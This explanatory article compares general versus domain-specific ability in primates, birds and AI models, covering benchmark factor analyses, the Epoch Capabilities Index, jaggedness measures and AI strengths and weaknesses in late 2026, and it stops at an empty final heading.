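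Species differences that held across all four domains accounted for 17% of the variance in performance, and those specific to one domain accounted for another 17%. Lasting differences between individuals of a species explained less than 4%. The remaining 66% was error, which is unsurprising because many tasks had only one to three trials.

The two figures of 17% imply a moderate G. If a species' level in each domain is the sum of a general part and an unrelated part specific to that domain, the correlation across species between levels in two domains is the general variance divided by the total, or 0.17/(0.17 + 0.17) = 0.5. At that correlation, if levels follow a bell curve, two species picked at random will rank in opposite orders in two domains about a third of the time. These estimates are rough because they rest on only seven species.

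Capuchins, for example, did better than macaques on the support tasks but worse on the transposition ones. Spider monkeys were exceptionally good at support tasks and orangutans at inhibition. Amici and colleagues connect both strengths with social life. Spider monkeys live in groups that often split up and merge again, so they may benefit from keeping track of relationships from incomplete information. Orangutans live dispersed and compete less directly for food, so they may have less need to act on impulse. These explanations are speculative, because the researchers proposed them after seeing which species did well.

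Some apparent specialisation might have come from the experimenters, because different people tested different species and four of the six worked on only one domain. When Amici and colleagues analysed only the three monkey species, all tested by the same person, domain-specific differences still accounted for 13%.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The headline percentages measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly.

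| Study | Data | Figure for the general factor | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaner and colleagues | Rankings of 24 genera | 85% | Pairwise rankings that one overall order reproduces |
| Reader and colleagues | Counts of reported behaviour in 62 species | 65% | Variance between species |
| *A Modular Mind?* | Task results of 99 animals from seven species | 17% | Variance in individual performance, including error |

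Amici and colleagues describe the 85% as a share of variance, which makes the contrast with their 17% look larger than it is. Chance success on a few trials adds error to individual results, but much of that error cancels out when researchers average over a species.

A disagreement remains, because Deaner and colleagues found no domain-specific differences. They used rankings, which discard information about individual trials, but this alone would not have hidden the specialisation. When Amici and colleagues converted their own data to species rankings, the general effect rose to 24% and the domain-specific effect to 32%.

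The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation. Deaner and colleagues included tool use and learning to discriminate objects, at which great apes are known to excel, but almost no tests of inhibition. Their data were also patchy, and a specialist is hard to detect if nobody has tested it outside its speciality. Schmitt and colleagues gave long-tailed macaques and olive baboons the same broad set of physical and social tasks, and also found that the species differed in particular domains rather than in all of them.

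The range of species studied probably matters too. Suppose general ability has a variance of 4 across all primates, and abilities specific to each domain have a variance of 1. Levels in two domains then correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. If a researcher studies only the more capable species, the general variance might drop to 1, and the correlation would fall to 0.5 even though the animals' abilities haven't changed. Most of the seven species in *A Modular Mind?* rank near the top of the order that Deaner and colleagues found, and none is a lemur. Amici and colleagues doubt that this explains the conflict, since similar species might also look more uniform. But specialised strengths do stand out more when species differ less in general ability.

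All of these studies leave open what G consists of. Distinct abilities can evolve together because the same way of life favours them all. Living in groups, for example, might favour both social coordination and reasoning by analogy. Deaner and colleagues suggested looking within species for evidence of a single mechanism, but the test batteries given within species provide only weak evidence of one. However, species averages are less noisy than individual scores, so the higher correlations across species could reflect better measurement as well as abilities that evolved together.

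### When species trade places

The most detailed comparison between humans and other apes is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). They gave ten tasks about the physical world and six about the social world to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The table shows the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

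| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Following a reward as its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding food from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
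| Pointing out the cup with the reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall, but chimpanzees were significantly better at three of them and worse at four. Chimpanzees scored higher than orangutans on 14 of the 16 tasks and two percentage points lower on the other two. A single scale therefore describes the two apes quite well, but it fails when children are included.

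The size of the social gap depends on how the scales are weighted. Herrmann and colleagues averaged three social scales, one of which was just the copying task, with three trials. Without that scale, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The researchers also acknowledge that "social" may be the wrong label. Children did better on the physical tasks that required working out an unseen cause, so their advantage might lie in understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions.

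Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the children and apes in the experiment differed in more than species. The children lived in families where people had pointed things out to them every day, while the apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre. The groups also differed in age, recruitment and details of the test procedure. Apes took the tests behind mesh or a panel in their own quarters, while children took them in a laboratory with a parent.

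Rearing is the most serious of these objections. We might expect a barrier to hurt apes on physical tasks as well, but practice with human gestures would help mainly on social tasks, which is where Herrmann and colleagues found the gap. In an earlier study of children and apes by Tomasello and colleagues, two of the apes had grown up in human cultural surroundings. Leavens found that these two did about as well as the children at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. Two animals are too few to show how much of the gap rearing explains, but their results make it unsafe to attribute all of it to evolution.

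Lack of practice can also make humans look worse. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, flashed numerals at scattered positions on a screen, covered them and asked participants to touch the positions in numerical order. With the shortest exposure, about a fifth of a second, the young chimpanzee Ayumu was far more accurate than university students. But Ayumu had trained extensively and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice*, found that people could match Ayumu's accuracy with practice. Ayumu's advantage over the students therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memories than humans.

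Reversals also appear between much more distantly related animals, such as birds and apes. Simone Pika and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the test battery of Herrmann and colleagues for eight hand-raised ravens. By four months of age, the ravens performed about as well as the chimpanzees and orangutans on most scales, though not on spatial tasks. Eight hand-raised birds may not represent ravens in general, but the result is hard to reconcile with any ranking that places mammals above birds.

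Food-storing birds are the standard example of a specialised ability. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of pine seeds each autumn and recover many of them months later. *Performance of four seed-caching corvid species in operant tests of nonspatial and spatial memory* (Olson et al., 1995) compared them with three species of jay. The nutcrackers did best of the four species at remembering locations, but not at remembering colours. Both tests used similar equipment and rewards, so motivation is unlikely to explain the difference.

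A general ranking of species can be useful even though the order reverses on some tasks. A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 between domains means that the species with the higher general score is more likely to do better on an unfamiliar task. This prediction is more reliable when neither species is specialized for the task.

### How much of human power is individual intelligence?

Humans have far more power over their surroundings than chimpanzees do, although two-year-old children and chimpanzees are about equally good at finding hidden food. Some evolutionary psychologists attribute humans' greater power to a flexible capacity for reasoning, which lets people work out how to live in almost any environment. In their account, language and learning from others amplify what individual minds can do.

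Herrmann and colleagues' cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating and understanding intentions. They propose that children use these skills to absorb their group's knowledge, which produces most of the abilities that set adults apart from apes. If so, there should be an age at which children are ahead of apes in social skills but not yet in reasoning about the physical world, whereas a purely general advantage should show up equally in both.

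The uneven gap at age two and a half supports the cultural account, subject to the objection about rearing. The tie on physical tasks is weaker evidence, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and toddlers who already match them may develop better reasoning as their brains mature, with or without much help from culture. Burkart and colleagues also favour a cultural approach in their review, but they think social input helps build general intelligence during development, so the two explanations can both be true. Among non-human primates, too, species that often learn from others also tend to use tools (a correlation of 0.69) and invent new behaviour (0.55).

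Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because other animals do not become like humans by living among them. Researchers spent years trying to teach language to apes, dolphins, sea lions and a parrot. When Macphail reviewed these programmes in 1987, none had convinced psychologists in general that an animal could form sentences. Macphail concluded that learning to talk may be the cause of humans' greater intelligence rather than its result. Either way, an individual needs some inborn capacity to use what others know.

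Nobody has measured how much individual intelligence and accumulated culture each contribute to human power, and it may be impossible to separate their contributions fully if each is of little use without the other. Human history separates them to some extent. People who lived 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no writing, metal tools or farms, so most of the difference in power between them and us must come from accumulated culture. A species can therefore become vastly more powerful with little change in the intelligence of its individual members.

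## Do AI models differ mainly in one general capability?

AI models are easier to test than animals, because a researcher can put the same questions to hundreds of them under the same conditions. The tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark might consist of graduate-level science questions, and another of tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer. To look for a general capability, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then extract factors from the scores as psychologists do with human scores.

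### One large factor

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Ninety-six configurations, each a model at one setting such as high or low reasoning effort, had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. Four benchmarks imitate paid work, such as carrying out a bank's procedures, and the rest cover subjects such as scientific knowledge, physics problems, coding and long documents. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, compared with the usual 40–60% for human test batteries. This is close to the 81% expected if every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation of 0.79.

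With a correlation of 0.79 and bell-shaped scores, a model in the top half on one benchmark has about a 79% chance of being in the top half on another. It is also more common for one model to beat another on every benchmark than for one person to beat another on every test. If all twelve benchmarks correlate at 0.79, one model beats the other on all of them in about 42% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 15% at a correlation of 0.5.

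*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found much the same across 156 models and ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. However, the scores came from the same leaderboard that Zhu used, so the agreement between the two studies is only weak confirmation.

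*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested the creativity of 83 models on 67 sets of tasks in six areas, including humour, storytelling and scientific ideas. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance in the six area scores. On five tasks that people also took, creativity was significantly more general in the models than in the people. The overall creativity score correlated at only 0.55 with a test of abstract reasoning and 0.62 with a test of knowledge, so a model's creativity is not simply its general capability.

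These results extend a pattern from earlier models. According to Zhu, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and twelve tests in 2024. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to describe 29 models on 27 tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns kept five factors for 19 reasoning tasks. In 2026, Aviya Maimon and colleagues recovered eight factors from 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

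Most of these researchers chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in random data of the same size.

| Study | Tests | Factors kept | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaty and colleagues | 6 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Zhu | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Kearns | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis |
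| Burnell and colleagues | 27 | 3 | Parallel analysis |
| Maimon and colleagues | 44 | 8 | Kaiser's rule and a variance threshold |

The studies with few tests found one factor, and those with many found several. A narrower ability can show up as a factor only if several tests draw on it, and a small set of tests may include just one or two that do. Beaty and colleagues also averaged their 67 sets of tasks into six scores before looking for factors, which hides differences within each area.

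The number of abilities a study finds also depends on its rule for keeping components. In Zhu's data, a second component had to explain about 13% of the variance to be kept, and the actual one explained about 8%. A real but modest second ability would have failed this test. Kaiser's rule errs toward keeping too many components. It keeps any component that explains more variance than a single test does, but with 60 models and 44 benchmarks, even random scores would produce a component that explains more variance than three tests do. Maimon's eight factors may be real, but passing Kaiser's rule is weak evidence that they are.

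### What a single number misses

A more practical test of a single number is how well it predicts scores that weren't used to compute it. Zhu withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted each configuration's score on it from its scores on the other eleven. For the four work benchmarks, the plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the reduction in squared error is 0.019 to 0.055.

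Those figures come from linear methods, which add up the inputs with different weights. Zhu also tried methods based on decision trees, which group cases by whether a score is above or below a threshold. With these, three factors predicted worse than the plain average did. But the tree methods were less accurate than the linear ones even when given only the average, and 96 cases are few for such flexible methods, so the linear result should count for more. Neither result shows that paid work requires a separate ability. The extra factors improved predictions at least as much for the eight other benchmarks, and the work benchmarks did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

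An average that explains 77% of the variance still leaves large prediction errors, typically 0.47 standard deviations. Suppose one model's predicted score on a new benchmark is half a standard deviation above another's. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the model with the lower prediction will score higher about 23% of the time.

Such reversals occur even among the best models. In the creativity study, Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but was not in the top five in any other area. Beaty and colleagues found that no model led in all six areas.

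A test unlike the usual benchmarks can reveal more than another similar one. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use with people and gave them to ten models. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. But their scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and chooses the missing one, correlated with those averages at only 0.09. Visual reasoning may therefore be largely separate from what the standard benchmarks measure, but with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

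Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened over time. The analysis grouped models by release date and used four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released in the following months, and 64% among four released from September 2024. The last period began with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that these models made the ability to search deeply for a solution less closely correlated with the ability to recall a broad range of facts.

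Four models are too few to show this. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of a little over 60% on average, so 64% is weak evidence for any conclusion. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample cannot confirm a second factor. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026, which includes many reasoning models, still has one dominant component. But it combines models from different periods, so the overall figure could understate specialisation among models released at the same time.

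### Newer and larger models

Mixing old and new models raises the correlations between benchmark scores. Suppose a psychologist gave several tests to people aged 3 to 30. The adults would beat the toddlers at almost everything, so the tests would correlate strongly even if abilities were unrelated among people of the same age. AI models released several years apart differ in a similar way. The research organisation Epoch AI gives this as one reason that some benchmarks correlate highly even though current models differ on them.

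Zhu found that release date predicted about half of the variance in the general factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then subtracted the part of each benchmark score that release date predicted and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance, meaning the variance that the benchmarks share, fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Both figures come from an analysis with three factors, because a single factor would account for all of the common variance by definition.

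The size of the drop is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. Counting each model once, instead of once per setting, gives a drop of 24.1 points. But parallel analysis still kept exactly one factor after the adjustment, so progress over time explains only part of the general factor.

A rough calculation shows what this means for models released together. With an average correlation of 0.79, we can split the variance of each benchmark into 0.79 that reflects the general factor and 0.21 that is specific to the benchmark. If release date accounts for half of the general part and none of the rest, then among models of the same age the correlation is

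0.395 / (0.395 + 0.21) ≈ 0.65

That is still higher than typical for human tests, but one model would now beat another on all twelve benchmarks in only about 27% of pairs, down from 42%.

Kearns made a similar adjustment for size. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) tend to do better at most tasks. Among the openly available models in the study, size explained 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the task. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between the 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. If all the tasks were equally correlated, the first component's share would fall from about 66% to 51%, which is within the human range.

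Kearns also found that the dominant factor depends on how the analysis treats scores near the floor and ceiling. A factor analysis of the raw scores gave one factor with 72% of the common variance. Kearns then stretched the ends of the scale, so that moving from 95% to 99% counts for more than moving from 50% to 54%, and added model size to the analysis. Two large factors, with 41% and 36%, replaced the dominant one. The stretching seems to have caused most of this change, because leaving out model size barely altered the figures. Zhu tried a similar stretch on different data and found the opposite, with the first factor's share rising to 91.8%. Kearns's factors could also correlate with each other, so two large factors don't rule out a general one above them.

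Whether to adjust for a model's age or size depends on the comparison. Newer models are more capable, so adjusting for release date removes real progress. The unadjusted factor is a good measure for a developer who wants to know whether this year's model is better than one from two years ago. A single number is less informative for someone choosing between two models released in the same month, who needs to know how they differ apart from the progress they share.

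Other features of the data probably inflate the general factor too. Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping internet text and that developers aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. If every developer buys better training data for both mathematics and coding, scores in the two subjects will rise together even if training on one does not improve the other.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Zhu's set included two versions of the same command-line test and two tests from another family. It excluded the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it. Across a different set of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. The gap suggests some specialisation, but scores in different categories are still strongly correlated.

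### A single scale for AI models

Epoch AI uses these correlations to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number for its general capability. No single benchmark could do this for long, because early models score near zero on hard benchmarks and recent models score near 100% on easy ones, which makes the models in each group hard to tell apart.

The statistical model behind the index, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, places models and benchmarks on the same scale. It resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a person's ability and the difficulty of test questions together. In its logistic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

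score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for a model with a capability of 150, 73% for one at 160, and 88% for one at 170.

Fitting all the scores at once allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. For example, an old model and a new one can be compared if each shares a benchmark with a model released between them. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

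Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record by November 2026, with a score of 174. Epoch keeps adding benchmarks and refitting the whole statistical model, so scores can shift even for AI models with no new results. During the year it also switched to a Bayesian method meant to give better estimates of uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

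Tim H (2026) describes a weakness at the top of the new version's scale in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability, and an analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. On the example benchmark above, 99% implies a capability of 196, while 99.9% implies 219. Results on other benchmarks would reduce the effect, but the arbitrary choice of replacement score can still move the top models in the ranking.

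The index can't show whether one dimension is enough, because it is built on that assumption. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale, to show some of what the overall score hides. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160.

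A model with a higher overall score can still score lower in a particular field. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an overall score of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A company that picked a programming assistant by overall score would have chosen the model with the lower software engineering score.

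The distances between scores are harder to interpret than the order. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Lewis argues that the spacing, as with IQ, comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. The benchmark scores don't guarantee that ten points represent the same amount of ability near the bottom of the index as near the top.

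An employer also can't tell from a model's high position on the scale whether it can do a particular job. Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Epoch's second dimension

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its index to find what the index leaves out. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and explained about half of the variance. In a large battery, that corresponds to an average correlation between benchmarks of at most about 0.5, which is similar to human tests and well below the 0.79 in Zhu's data.

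The breadth of the tests may explain much of the difference. Epoch's data covered games, video and the use of ordinary computer programs, as well as the usual questions and coding problems. The data also had many missing scores, which Epoch estimated from models with similar scores. These estimates could have changed the correlations in ways that are hard to assess.

The second component was borderline statistically significant, and the remaining components looked like noise. Models scored high on the second if they were better at carrying out long tasks on a computer than their general capability would suggest, but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

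Epoch offers two explanations for the general component. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but they improve together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of them at once. Researchers who study human intelligence have the same dispute.

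Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Epoch considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks without this making its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also supports that explanation, though they might spend the money even if skills carried over well between industries. But early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed systems built for specific language tasks, which is hard to explain unless some of what they learned was general.

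Ilić and Gignac raised a related doubt about their own general factor. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled the knowledge and skill people acquire through learning more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Similarly, a student who has studied every subject on the syllabus will do well in every exam, but you can't tell from the marks alone how the student would cope with an unfamiliar subject.

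The explanations make different predictions about a new kind of model. If capability is deep, a developer who trains a model hard on chemistry should also see it improve at law. If it is contingent, the developer could produce a model that is far ahead in chemistry and mediocre at law, and the strong correlations among today's models would not help predict that. Some AI systems are already this uneven. AlphaGo, for example, played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. It doesn't appear in any of these analyses because they include only models general enough to take the tests.

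## How uneven are AI abilities compared with human ones?

AI models differ from one another mostly along one dimension, yet each has uneven abilities compared with a person. For example, a model may solve competition mathematics problems but misread a clock. To see how models can differ mostly along one dimension and still be uneven by human standards, suppose three models take tests of mathematics and visual reasoning, and we express their scores in human standard deviations (SDs) above or below the human average.

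| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1 | −2 | 3 |
| Y | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| Z | +3 | 0 | 3 |

The two scores correlate perfectly across the models, so a single factor explains all of the variance. Yet every model is 3 SDs better at mathematics than at visual reasoning, relative to people. Factor analysis can't detect this gap because it first rescales every test to the same average and variance. That turns X's scores into −1.22 on both tests, Y's into 0 and Z's into +1.22. The rescaling removes the models' averages, +2 in mathematics and −1 in visual reasoning, and the gap is the difference between them.

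Unevenness here means how far a system's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern. AI researchers often call it jaggedness. Dell'Acqua and colleagues applied the term to AI in 2023, after finding that office workers could not use a task's apparent difficulty to predict whether AI would do it well.

Haznitrama and colleagues found one dominant factor across 156 models, but they also found that people and models struggle with different parts of the same tests. In one test, the participant opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes needlessly. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they relied on memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the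 picture, although the text added no information. Only 11 people took part, but nearly all did well, so a larger sample would probably show the same contrast.

### Measuring unevenness against a human baseline

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index of unevenness that keeps the information factor analysis discards. The researchers, all from Google DeepMind, first compare a model's score xᵢ on task i with the human average μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ:

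zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

They then clip values beyond some limit, such as ±3, so that one vastly superhuman score can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values across the N tasks:

J = √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N)

A model that is 2 SDs above people at everything has a J of 0, and so does one that is 2 SDs below them at everything. Models X, Y and Z each have a J of 1.5, although Z's average level is 2 SDs above X's.

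Morris and colleagues illustrated the method with two tests. People averaged 6.24 (SD 3.5) on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition, and 64.2% (SD 22.8 points) on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | AIME score | z | ARC-AGI-1 score | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

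On these figures, Gemini became less uneven because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics. But with only two tasks, J is half the gap between their scores, so another pair of tasks could give a very different value.

The baselines also differ. The AIME figures come from students who qualified through earlier competitions, while the people who solved the visual puzzles were not selected for expertise. Compared with ordinary adults, both models might be more than 3 SDs ahead in mathematics. Clipping would then set both mathematics values to 3, and J would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

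Test ceilings also lower J. A model with full marks on both tests would get z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and so a J of 0.47. As models approach full marks, their J must approach 0.47, whatever their abilities beyond the range of the tests. Clipping has a similar effect at the top of the scale. A model 4 SDs above people on one task and 10 SDs above them on another gets a J of 0.

Individual people are uneven too, which is why Morris and colleagues compare models with population averages. If two tests correlate at 0.5 among people, the gap between a person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of 1. About 7% of people would have a gap at least as large as Gemini 3 Pro's 1.82, and about 0.3% would have one at least as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.01.

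### Difficulty scales and ability profiles

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure something different, which they call generality: whether a system solves problems consistently up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that it solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under the curve of ψ(h), and its spread S measures how far the curve departs from a single sharp drop:

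S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. Suppose one system solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, while another solves a random half of the problems at every level up to 10. Both have a capability of 5. The first has a spread of 0, so its generality is infinite, while the second has a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2.

If two systems are both perfectly general, the more capable one solves every problem that the other solves. Real systems are not perfectly general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs could continue series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed at simpler series with other patterns, so they were less general than most of the people. On another set of tasks, though, simple learning programs were more general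 than people of similar capability.

The result depends on how the researcher defines difficulty, because a change that makes no difference to people can make a problem much harder for a model. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, researchers at Apple took a word problem about counting kiwis and added that five of them were smaller than average. This doesn't affect the answer, but in 2025 every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes more generally how a model may answer one question correctly and a similar one wrongly, and how users find it hard to predict which. The index J doesn't measure this unevenness within a task, because it uses only the model's average score on each task.

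Zhou and colleagues (2025) built scales that measure how much a task demands of different cognitive abilities. A model's ability profile shows how much demand the model can meet on each scale. This profile is easier to interpret than a benchmark average that mixes easy and hard questions of many kinds.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities, worth 10 points each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities.

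| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

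In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only these two models, so the table predates a year of rapid progress.

The total more than doubled, but the ten scores became slightly less even. Their standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points because mathematics and reasoning improved greatly while three abilities did not improve at all. These figures also understate unevenness above the human level, since a model with full marks in mathematics can't score higher by proving new theorems.

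Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile, because a model could score 90% overall and still be unable to form lasting memories. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly compares systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties. It distinguishes a system that beats the median person on all ten from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten.

### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

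AI's most striking strength is mathematics, where it has helped solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of that name in September 2026, reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) found that between 2023 and 2026 AI passed expert baselines in graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software engineering benchmarks and structured medical diagnosis. All of these tasks are well specified and easy to score.

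GPT-6 Astra can also learn the rules of unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, a player must work out the rules and goal of a simple game by trial and error. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and up to 99.9% when the test setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

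AI has been much weaker at inventing new training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models tried to match the improvement from a technique that human researchers had recently invented. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing it. They ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

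Those models fell far short of a successful piece of research, but that doesn't show they are worse than the typical researcher. Epoch chose a technique that had worked, and many human researchers would also fail to invent something as good on request. The 15% comes from a single technique, so it may not be typical of machine learning research as a whole.

AI is weak at inventing methods, but it can still speed up research a great deal by running experiments quickly, even if people have most of the best ideas. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reports that AI proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were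 advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

Learning from experience was another weak point in 2026. In July, Bogaart and colleagues introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that models struggle to get better at a difficult task through repeated attempts. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 seems to conflict with this, but Astra came out two months later, and working out the rules of a simple game may be easier than becoming skilled at a complicated one.

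Models also had trouble with some everyday tasks. TinyFish (2026), drawing on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, reported in spring that a leading model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Later models may well do better. Astra still failed a substantial share of the computer-use tasks in the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, scoring 72.6%, up from 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model.

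### Why are AI abilities uneven?

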